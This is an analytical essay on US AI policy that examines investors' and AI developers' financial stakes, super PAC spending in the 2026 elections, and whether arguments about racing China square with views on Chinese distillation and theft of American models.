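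Officials normally can't work on matters that affect their own investments, so the White House gave Sacks ethics waivers. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called them a "sham" that lacked rigorous analysis. Sacks answered on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in holdings and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

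Both accounts could be accurate. Selling xAI and Meta shares during a boom may well have cost him a fortune. It also ended his direct stakes in two large American model developers. His remaining holdings are mostly in companies that are more likely to buy models than to sell them, so his financial interest is now in cheap models, whoever makes them. Reuters reported that he gave up the czar's job in March 2026, but his new post still lets him make recommendations on AI.

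### Leading the Future

In August 2025, some of these investors set up a political network called Leading the Future. It consists mainly of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. The network wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws.

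Leading the Future launched with about $100 million, at least some of it in pledges. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the group has raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million for or against candidates in 50 races. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. Together, these four people gave about 93% of the money raised.

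A related nonprofit, Build American AI, runs policy ads and doesn't have to name its donors. It had about $50 million on hand in August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

China has been part of the network's message from the beginning. Fortune (2025) reported that the network's launch statement promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, presented rapid development and light regulation as crucial to the race. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) reported that Vlasto said a month later that the candidates the network supports would pass a national framework that "wins the race against China".

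At least some of its advertisements made a different case. KION described one for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, that called him a Trump conservative and didn't mention AI directly. Campaigns use whatever message will win the seat, so the election results are a poor test of whether voters accept the race argument.

The network's biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the attacks had won Bores support. Bores still lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an opponent without gaining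 an obvious ally.

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries, according to CNBC. That success rate is weak evidence of its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that AI and cryptocurrency groups spread money over races their candidates were almost certain to win, which rewards allies and improves the groups' record. In competitive races, most of their money supported candidates who lost.

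In the November general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two of its committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Graham lost by 51.1% to 46.7% to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's candidate in Montana's 1st district also lost, but a Democrat it supported in Florida held his seat.

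Public First also had mixed results. It helped unseat a Republican in Colorado, but the candidates it backed in close House races in Florida and Alabama lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. The same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Electricity bills and local construction probably mattered to many more of these voters than Chinese espionage did.

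OpenAI has asked the government to act against distillation, and its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the main funders of a network that opposes strict AI rules. These positions don't conflict, because a company gains both from protection against copiers and from having few rules on its own conduct. Brockman said he gave the money in a personal capacity, and OpenAI has said that no outside political group speaks for it. Brockman's support shows that the network's donors don't all have an interest in playing down Chinese copying.

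Brockman has since stopped giving. Leading the Future had said the couple would contribute $50 million in total, but in June he told OpenAI's staff that they had "no plans to donate more at this time" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026) attributes his decision to pressure from staff in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for stronger rules.

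### What Anthropic and OpenAI stand to gain

The companies that complain most about copying have at least as much money at stake as the investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and are preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The American AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, has passed $100 billion this year. Together the two companies are worth around twenty times the higher figure, which makes sense only if people expect them to grow enormously and keep charging high prices.

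Cheap open models threaten those prices. If American businesses could no longer use Kimi K3, many would buy Claude or GPT instead. Anthropic would therefore benefit from a ban, which gives Sacks's complaint about its motives some basis, though the company hasn't asked for one. The developers' terms of service also protect them from American competitors.

The planned share sales complicate this. Saying that Chinese companies have copied its product through 151 million exchanges may help a company persuade officials to act, but it also suggests to future shareholders that the company's lead is easy to erode, so it may not help the share price. Anthropic's later announcement that its defences had cut the harvesting by 90% or more was better news for shareholders, which is a reason to treat it with more caution.

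Anthropic spends heavily on politics as well. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, and that the company has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it goes to elections. Safety rules could help Anthropic if smaller rivals found them harder to afford. That explanation fits SB 53 poorly, because the main duties fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. It fits licensing better, since experience with regulators and a large legal department would be an advantage.

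### Arguing from motive

Critics on each side tend to confuse three questions: whether a speaker has an interest in a position, whether that interest explains why the speaker holds it, and whether the position is true. Company announcements and campaign filings show that nearly everyone discussed here has such an interest. Andreessen, Horowitz, Sacks, Brockman and Amodei all stand to gain or lose from decisions they try to influence.

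It is harder to establish whether investors' financial interests explain their positions. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wants the government to make labs guard their work. Garry Tan, whose firm funds very young companies, would do nothing about distillation. a16z and Sequoia, which have stakes in both kinds of company, accept limited action. We would expect this pattern if money shaped their opinions, but investors also fund what they already believe in. Khosla may have backed OpenAI because he thought a few powerful, closely guarded models would matter most.

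Changes over time are more informative. Sacks was more sceptical of distillation claims in July 2026, after he had sold his xAI shares, than in January 2025, when he may still have owned them. A change soon after the sale would be some evidence that his holdings influenced his view. But the accused company, the political situation and his job had also changed, so the sequence alone proves little.

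Cases where a speaker's argument conflicts with their interests would provide better evidence. If an American company released an open model as good and as cheap as Moonshot's, start-ups would lose little from sanctions on Moonshot, and investors who had opposed sanctions only to keep costs down should stop objecting. Sequoia's proposal offers a similar test for Anthropic, which should be fairly willing to sell training rights to vetted American companies if its concern is China, but would refuse if it is worried about competition. A refusal wouldn't be conclusive, because Anthropic might also fear that buyers would release open models with dangerous abilities.

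Internal messages would also help, especially if people discussed China or theft differently in private. So would a record of someone taking a position against their financial interest. The OpenAI employees who funded the Guardrails Alliance supported stricter rules for their own employer, which probably pays them partly in shares. Anthropic says its defences against distillation are costing it revenue. This makes its concern about copying more credible, though companies also give up some revenue now to protect more later.

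Knowing why someone holds a position doesn't settle whether it is true. Steve Bannon, who has fought Sacks over AI policy, told NPR that the conflicts of interest weren't his main objection: "My bigger problem is his judgment." Still, a person's statement is weaker evidence when they have a stake in the matter. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that distillation has helped China a lot or only a little. An analyst with no stake might say "only a little" 80% of the time when that is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so hearing the analyst say it should raise the listener's estimate that it is true to 80%. An investor whose companies run on Chinese models might say it 90% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it is false, so hearing the investor say it should raise the estimate only to 56%.

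A speaker's financial interest is a reason to discount claims that others have to take on trust. Anthropic's account of its unpublished logs deserves a good deal of skepticism for this reason, because outsiders can't check what the logs contain. So does Andreessen's assumption that Chinese spies have penetrated every lab. Sacks's investments are not a reason to discount his argument that copying a model's answers differs from copying its weights, because anyone can check that argument without trusting him.

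## Whether the two claims can be held together

A person can consistently claim that regulation would let China win the AI race and that Chinese copying calls for little or no government action. But they need a further belief to connect the two claims, and the advocates don't all rely on the same one. Some of these beliefs are much more defensible than others.

### Contradictions, double standards and disagreements about remedies

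Critics sometimes find a contradiction by combining different people's views. Andreessen assumed in 2024 that China was copying everything, while Sacks doubted in 2026 that anyone had proved Moonshot copied Fable. Attributing both views to "the accelerationists" makes a disagreement between two investors look like a single inconsistent position.

A double standard is harder to spot, because each claim may be reasonable by itself. Sacks accepted OpenAI's undisclosed evidence against DeepSeek but wanted more evidence before believing Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot. Similarly, someone who asks for logs before believing that theft occurred should also ask for evidence before believing that a rule would seriously slow American developers. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, who want more rules, have estimated that slowdown, but opponents of regulation have seldom offered their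 own figures.

Applying an argument to the other side can reveal a double standard. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes doing this with people who say that chip controls backfire because scarcity forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. He asks whether America should then adopt extremely strict safety rules so that its own engineers benefit from the same hardship, and he says they promptly drop the argument. The question is fair, though we have only his account of these conversations.

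People can also agree that China copies a great deal but disagree about what to do. Someone who distrusts government may think that safety rules, sanctions and security mandates all do more harm than good. That view is consistent, but it depends little on China, since the same person would oppose the safety rules even if China had no AI industry. They use the race argument mainly to persuade other people.

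### A simple model of the lead

How much a rule endangers the American lead depends on where China's progress comes from. Purely as an illustration, suppose American capability grows by *g* points a year and Chinese models reach each level *t* years later. The gap between the two countries is then *g* × *t* points.

Epoch AI calculated that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its capabilities index since September 2024. Before Kimi K3, American AI leaders and policymakers had been counting on a lead of six to twelve months over China, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A six-month lead, the low end of that range, would be about 7 points (14 × 0.5).

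If a rule slowed American developers by 10%, to 12.6 points a year, and China advanced only by copying, China would still be half a year behind. For six months it would keep absorbing progress the Americans made before the rule, and then it would slow down too, leaving a gap of 12.6 × 0.5 = 6.3 points. Faster theft would narrow the gap much more. If China got each advance after three months instead of six, the gap would fall to 3.5 points without any rule.

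If China would advance at 14 points a year with nobody to copy, the same rule reduces America's lead by 1.4 points every year. The lead falls to 4.2 points after two years and to zero after five. An intermediate case assumes that half of any American slowdown carries over to China, again with a six-month delay.

| How China advances | Gap before the rule | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
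| Only by copying | 7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Half by copying | 7 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Independently | 7 | 4.2 | 0 |

The race argument is strongest when China depends little on copying, which is also when copying has done the least harm. Someone who thinks highly of Chinese engineers can consistently worry about regulation without worrying much about distillation. Someone who thinks China depends on American work should instead worry about theft, and has little reason to fear modest rules. It is much harder to argue at once that China depends on copying, that the copying hardly matters, and that a modest rule would end the American lead.

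Several analysts think China is closer to the independent case. Interconnects judged that if distillation contributed to Kimi K3, it did so "at most to a relatively small degree". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that distillation clearly contributed to K3 but explained nowhere near all of its performance, and that its preliminary score fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions on Chinese developers that commit large-scale fraud, but expects that stopping their distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress without ending it. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. None of these writers measured how much of China's progress came from copying, but their judgments support the advocates on this point.

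The assumed slowdown of 10% also favors the advocates, because it is far more than a disclosure law would cause. A rule that slowed American developers by 1% would shrink the seven-point lead by 0.14 points a year if China's progress were fully independent of theirs, so the lead would last fifty years.

The results also depend on how fast Chinese models improve. On Epoch AI's scores, the best Chinese model improved by about 12 points a year between R1 in January 2025 and K3 in July 2026. Measured from DeepSeek's V3, which came out 25 days before R1, the rate is nearly 16. China would keep falling behind at 12 points a year even if the 10% rule slowed America, but at nearly 16 it would catch up within five years without any rule.

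The model fits some of the data quite well. K3 scored 157.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. That 5.2-point gap should correspond to a lag of about 4.4 months, and the first American model to score higher than K3 came out 4.4 months before it. But Epoch AI found that since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of eight points and four months. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap should correspond to a lag of nearly seven months. The model also assumes steady progress, so it would be a poor guide if AI began to speed up its own development.

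The theft of model weights would matter even if Chinese developers had copied nothing so far. Suppose they are half a year behind. If they stole the best American model's weights and had the chips to use them, they would gain all seven points at once, whereas the 10% rule would give those points away over five years. Good engineers would also get more out of a stolen model than weak ones. Believing in Chinese talent can therefore justify indifference to distillation, but not to the theft of weights. Sacks respects this distinction, since he treats taking weights as theft and signed a plan that offered the labs help against intruders.

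Andreessen's assumption of nightly downloads is hard to reconcile with a race for the best model. With a lag of one day, the gap is about 0.04 points, so America has almost no lead to lose through regulation. He could answer that China, with its own engineers and all of America's research, would pull ahead once America slowed down. China's continuing lag is evidence against this, unless a chip shortage is holding it back. In that case, chip exports matter much more to the American lead than a bill like SB 1047.

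### Published charges of inconsistency

Alexander makes the fullest published charge of inconsistency. He complains that many of the people who panic over safety rules ignore or support chip exports, which would shrink the American lead far more than the rules would. He thinks they are attached to a story about government in which a movement with "safety" in its name is a convenient villain.

He also considers the argument that a very large American lead might frighten China into working harder on its own chips. He writes that someone who wants to keep the lead small for that reason can't also oppose safety regulation on the grounds that it might shrink the lead. This is a clear contradiction, though he doesn't say who holds both views.

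Mowshowitz makes much the same charge more harshly. He calls it "actively suicidal" to respond to a strong Chinese model by selling China the computing power to run it and build a better one.

Arnold (2025) complained in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that Washington was celebrating an AI Action Plan with a "light-touch" approach to regulation while the most advanced American research remained "critically vulnerable to theft and sabotage". This is somewhat unfair to the plan, which offered developers help with security. But developers could decline this help, and Arnold worries that a state intelligence service will exploit whichever lab does too little to protect itself.

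These charges assume that the prize is the best model, and Sacks can reply that he has a different race in mind.

### If the race is for users

Sacks has said that winning the AI race means "the world runs on the American technology stack ...", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI with him, called the idea that human-level AI is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If the race has no end point, a spy who obtains a model six months early gains no permanent advantage. This view is also Sacks's best answer to Alexander about selling chips to China.

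*The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, published by Just Security in late 2024, used the same reasoning. It appeared after Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some linked to the military, had used one of Meta's open Llama models. The article argued that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, because Chinese firms could distil them. It noted that Alibaba's Qwen sometimes identified itself as Claude. It concluded that the important question was whether the world would build on American or Chinese open models.

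For this defence to work, an advocate has to show that America loses few users to copying and would lose many under the rule in question. The defence is weak when the copying is done by distillation, because a free Chinese model improved this way takes users from American ones. It is stronger for espionage if an intelligence service runs the stolen model in secret, since that attracts no customers.

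The order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 is the best example of a government measure that might drive users away from American models. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the order helped Chinese developers and showed that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and its founder publicly lamented the restriction. R Street gives no count of customers who switched, but a business abroad would have good reason to prefer a model that nobody can turn off. This is an argument against orders that withdraw models, not against disclosure laws.

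Sacks can use the defence to support chip sales and oppose rules on businesses that use AI. a16z can use it for its work on open models, but it fits the firm's campaign against SB 1047 less well. Transformer reported that a website a16z paid for warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill covered only the most expensive models, so the firm would have to argue that it might have affected worldwide adoption by discouraging American companies from publishing such models.

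### If only speed can help

Some people conclude from the leaks that America should develop AI faster. Semafor described the view that American models need to stay far enough ahead of Chinese ones, and noted that the government was meanwhile asking developers to hold models back for a month of security checks. Horowitz takes a similar position because he thinks secrecy fails and restrictions only slow Americans down.

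In the model, however, speed and security are equally valuable if China advances by copying. The gap is American speed times the lag (*g* × *t*), so lengthening the lag by 10% widens the gap as much as increasing American speed by 10%. A security measure that slowed the labs by 10% would still widen the gap overall if it lengthened a half-year lag by more than about 20 days.

Speed helps less when leaks are worse. With a lag of one day, doubling American speed would raise the gap from 0.04 points to 0.08, while delaying thieves by a month at the original speed would raise it to 1.2. An advocate of speed therefore has to show that security can't delay a thief by even a few weeks. Anthropic's recent results and the late release of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 suggest that security can delay distillation, but there is no comparable evidence about the theft of weights.

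Speed helps much more if China advances independently, because an extra 10% would then add 1.4 points to the lead every year. But in that case the reason to hurry is Chinese competence, and leaks have little to do with it.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner adds that a narrow win may not be enough, because a lead of one or two months, unlike a lead of one or two years, would not give America time to make extremely powerful systems safe. He also points out that Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal the same secrets, and outrunning China would not prevent that. Andreessen could answer the safety argument by denying that AI is so dangerous, but the point about other thieves is harder for him to dismiss, because he does worry about what hostile governments would do with AI.

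Going faster also costs money, and copying may reduce the money available. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that open-source software depends mostly on people's donated time, while training a model also requires a great deal of hardware and energy. If the distillation claims are right, he writes, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Artzi, a Cornell professor, discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind.

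One reply is that free substitutes needn't discourage investment, as Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market. Linux does many of the same jobs as Windows, yet companies made money by building Android and much of cloud computing on it. This shows that an industry can prosper alongside a free rival, but Linux's developers didn't need a new version of Windows before they could improve their own system. If Chinese developers do need the next Claude to improve their models, a fall in American investment would slow both countries.

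Semafor also described how the labs could stop distillation without slowing down, by keeping their best models to themselves and using them to run their own businesses. This would give a few companies a huge advantage, so investors in start-ups would probably like it even less than regulation.

### If security is the companies' job

Stout makes the best case for leaving developers to prevent distillation of their models. The company that sells access to a model can see new accounts, payments, the use of proxies and patterns in the questions long before any regulator could. He calls such companies the likely "least-cost avoiders", meaning those who can prevent the harm most cheaply. He argues that if the government restricted open models while tolerating poor security at the labs, it would protect the labs from the consequences of their failures and give them less reason to improve.

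Stout is right about who can see the traffic. But in law and economics, identifying the least-cost avoider is usually a reason to make that party liable if it fails to act. His reasoning would therefore support a legal duty on the labs at least as well as it supports leaving them alone. He doesn't propose such a duty, though he does want someone to "harden the laboratories".

Private security is enough only if companies are able to stop the thieves and would lose enough from theft to make the effort worthwhile. Both conditions are plausible for distillation, although one company's weak defences make copying easier for everyone. They are much less plausible for model weights, because RAND's researchers thought any developer would need government help to stop a state's best effort.

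The race argument makes the second condition harder to meet. If thieves took OpenAI's weights, OpenAI would lose some of its sales. If Andreessen is right that Chinese dominance is the greatest risk of AI, the rest of the country would lose far more, and OpenAI has no commercial reason to pay to prevent that loss. Leaving security to the companies is defensible if the stakes are only commercial, but anyone who thinks the future of the West depends on it needs to explain why a company's ordinary self-interest would be enough.

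Sacks can and does use this defence for distillation. It is awkward for a16z, which told California's legislature that a duty to take reasonable precautions was too expensive. If developers should protect themselves anyway, they should bear most of that cost even without the law. The firm could still object to lawsuits, paperwork and differing state requirements, and those objections might justify asking for a simpler federal duty.

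### If the remedies cost more than the theft

A person can think copying does harm and still oppose sanctions or bans. An Entity List designation would leave Kimi K3 available to Americans. Stout points out that using emergency economic powers to ban a free model would conflict with an exemption for informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked some restrictions on TikTok in 2020.

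Stout also cites a study by Ernest Liu and colleagues of American export controls on China from 2007. The controls reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in those technologies. This is better evidence than the usual assertion that controls backfire, but it doesn't show that the extra research made up for what the firms had lost. Alexander's question about strict American safety rules also applies here.

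Advocates who use this defence have to compare the harm a particular remedy would do with the harm it would prevent. They have a good case against a general ban on Chinese models, which would hurt many American start-ups and couldn't recall copies that people already have. Narrower measures are harder to reject on these grounds. Fedasiuk would punish large-scale fraud and leave distillation itself alone. Wildeford and Bearman also recommend sanctions in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. They further suggest that developers check the identity of high-volume customers and sue the resellers who supply false accounts, and neither step would stop a start-up from using Kimi K3.

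Gurley, the start-ups and Jensen Huang can all use the defence, because they mostly object to restrictions on using Chinese models. Tan needs a stronger version, because he would do nothing about distillation. He has to believe that even the narrow measures do more harm than the copying.

Anyone who uses the China race argument should give lead lost to copying the same weight as lead lost to regulation. An advocate who finds a delay of a few days intolerable when a safety law causes it can't call it trivial when Chinese copying shrinks the lead by the same amount.

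### Applying the test to critics

Some critics think the race is largely an invention. Transformer reports that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence, and that the government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one big project. Lawfare documents how officials use the race to justify haste, quoting Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that AI systems fail to do what people intend. The race can be useful to politicians without being imaginary, but China's plans are evidence about what its government wants.

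A critic who accepts this picture can't also argue that theft is urgent because China would win the race. But there are other good reasons to take theft seriously, since criminals could misuse stolen weights and fraud is wrong whatever Beijing's plans are. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports many groups that work on the dangers of AI.

Wildeford and Bearman do think the race matters. They say that distillation erodes the American lead and could help China's military, but they concede that how much capability it transfers is "unclear and disputed". One reader complained that most of their article assumes a large transfer anyway. The complaint is partly fair, though governments often have to act before they know how large a threat is. If Wildeford and Bearman may recommend sanctions on uncertain evidence of harm, Sacks may oppose a rule on uncertain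 evidence of delay. In either case, the weaker the evidence, the smaller the downsides of the recommended policy should be.

They also compare today's fears with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them. They argue that distillation makes Chinese developers look more self-sufficient than they are. In the model, less self-sufficiency puts China closer to the copying case, where modest safety rules do little harm and theft does a lot. Worrying about theft while supporting such rules is therefore coherent too, and it depends on the opposite judgment about Chinese engineers.

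### Applying it to the developers

The American developers cite China both when they ask for fewer restrictions and when they ask for protection. According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI wants to train on other people's work because of China, and to stop Chinese companies from training on OpenAI's work. Both policies might help an American company stay ahead, so they don't contradict each other. But OpenAI would have to defend them as national strategy, because a general principle about who may learn from whose work would not support both.

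Aschenbrenner found a worse inconsistency in the labs' behavior. He wrote in 2024 that they talked about building a technology that would determine America's security but protected it the way an ordinary start-up protects its software, and he called this "mental dissonance". The labs have since tightened their security, and Anthropic has accepted some trade-offs to do so.

Anthropic's main difficulty is that it keeps its models closed partly so that authoritarian governments can't have them, but also says that Chinese companies copy them on an enormous scale. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reported that Anthropic was calling for government help against Alibaba and other Chinese companies because existing export controls don't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. The blogger Alberto, in *White House's Response to China Lacks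 Confidence in America*, asks why anyone should accept closed models in the public interest if nobody can stop China from distilling them. He thinks Anthropic should publish its gains before China does.

This applies Horowitz's argument about spies to distillation, and it has the same weakness, since copying gives rivals less than publication would. Still, Alberto has identified a real tension, because the more completely Anthropic says Chinese companies have copied Claude, the less it can claim to have achieved by keeping it closed.

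Anthropic says it opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models", but Just Security reads its position as sparing open models from companies such as Mistral and Nvidia while using unproven allegations of distillation to ban Chinese ones. Anthropic hasn't asked for that ban. But if it wants the government to act on its accusations, it should accept the standard of proof it would want if a competitor accused it of copying.

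OpenAI's Dean Ball can consistently argue that open models discourage investment in the frontier and that the frontier remains steep and valuable, although Stout calls this an outright contradiction. A new drug can be very valuable to patients and still be a bad investment if rivals can copy it the next day. Ball's claims would conflict only if customers kept paying enough for the best model to cover its costs, and he and Stout disagree about whether they would.

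Developers want energy, faster construction and relief from privacy and copyright rules, and they often cite China as the reason. Lohn (2026) argued in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that Congress should first demand assurances that developers can protect the technology, since otherwise Americans would make sacrifices for something that benefits China. This bargain would test both developers and their investors, because people who believe the race argument should want government support to depend on keeping the lead.

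No developer could honestly guarantee that its weights are safe from a determined state, so the condition would have to require a certain level of effort. Lohn called the security provisions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act "generic" and "abstract", and wanted more specific federal requirements for companies large enough to afford them. If Congress won't pass a law, he suggested, the federal cybersecurity agency might be able to issue binding directives to AI developers, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways under both Biden and Trump.
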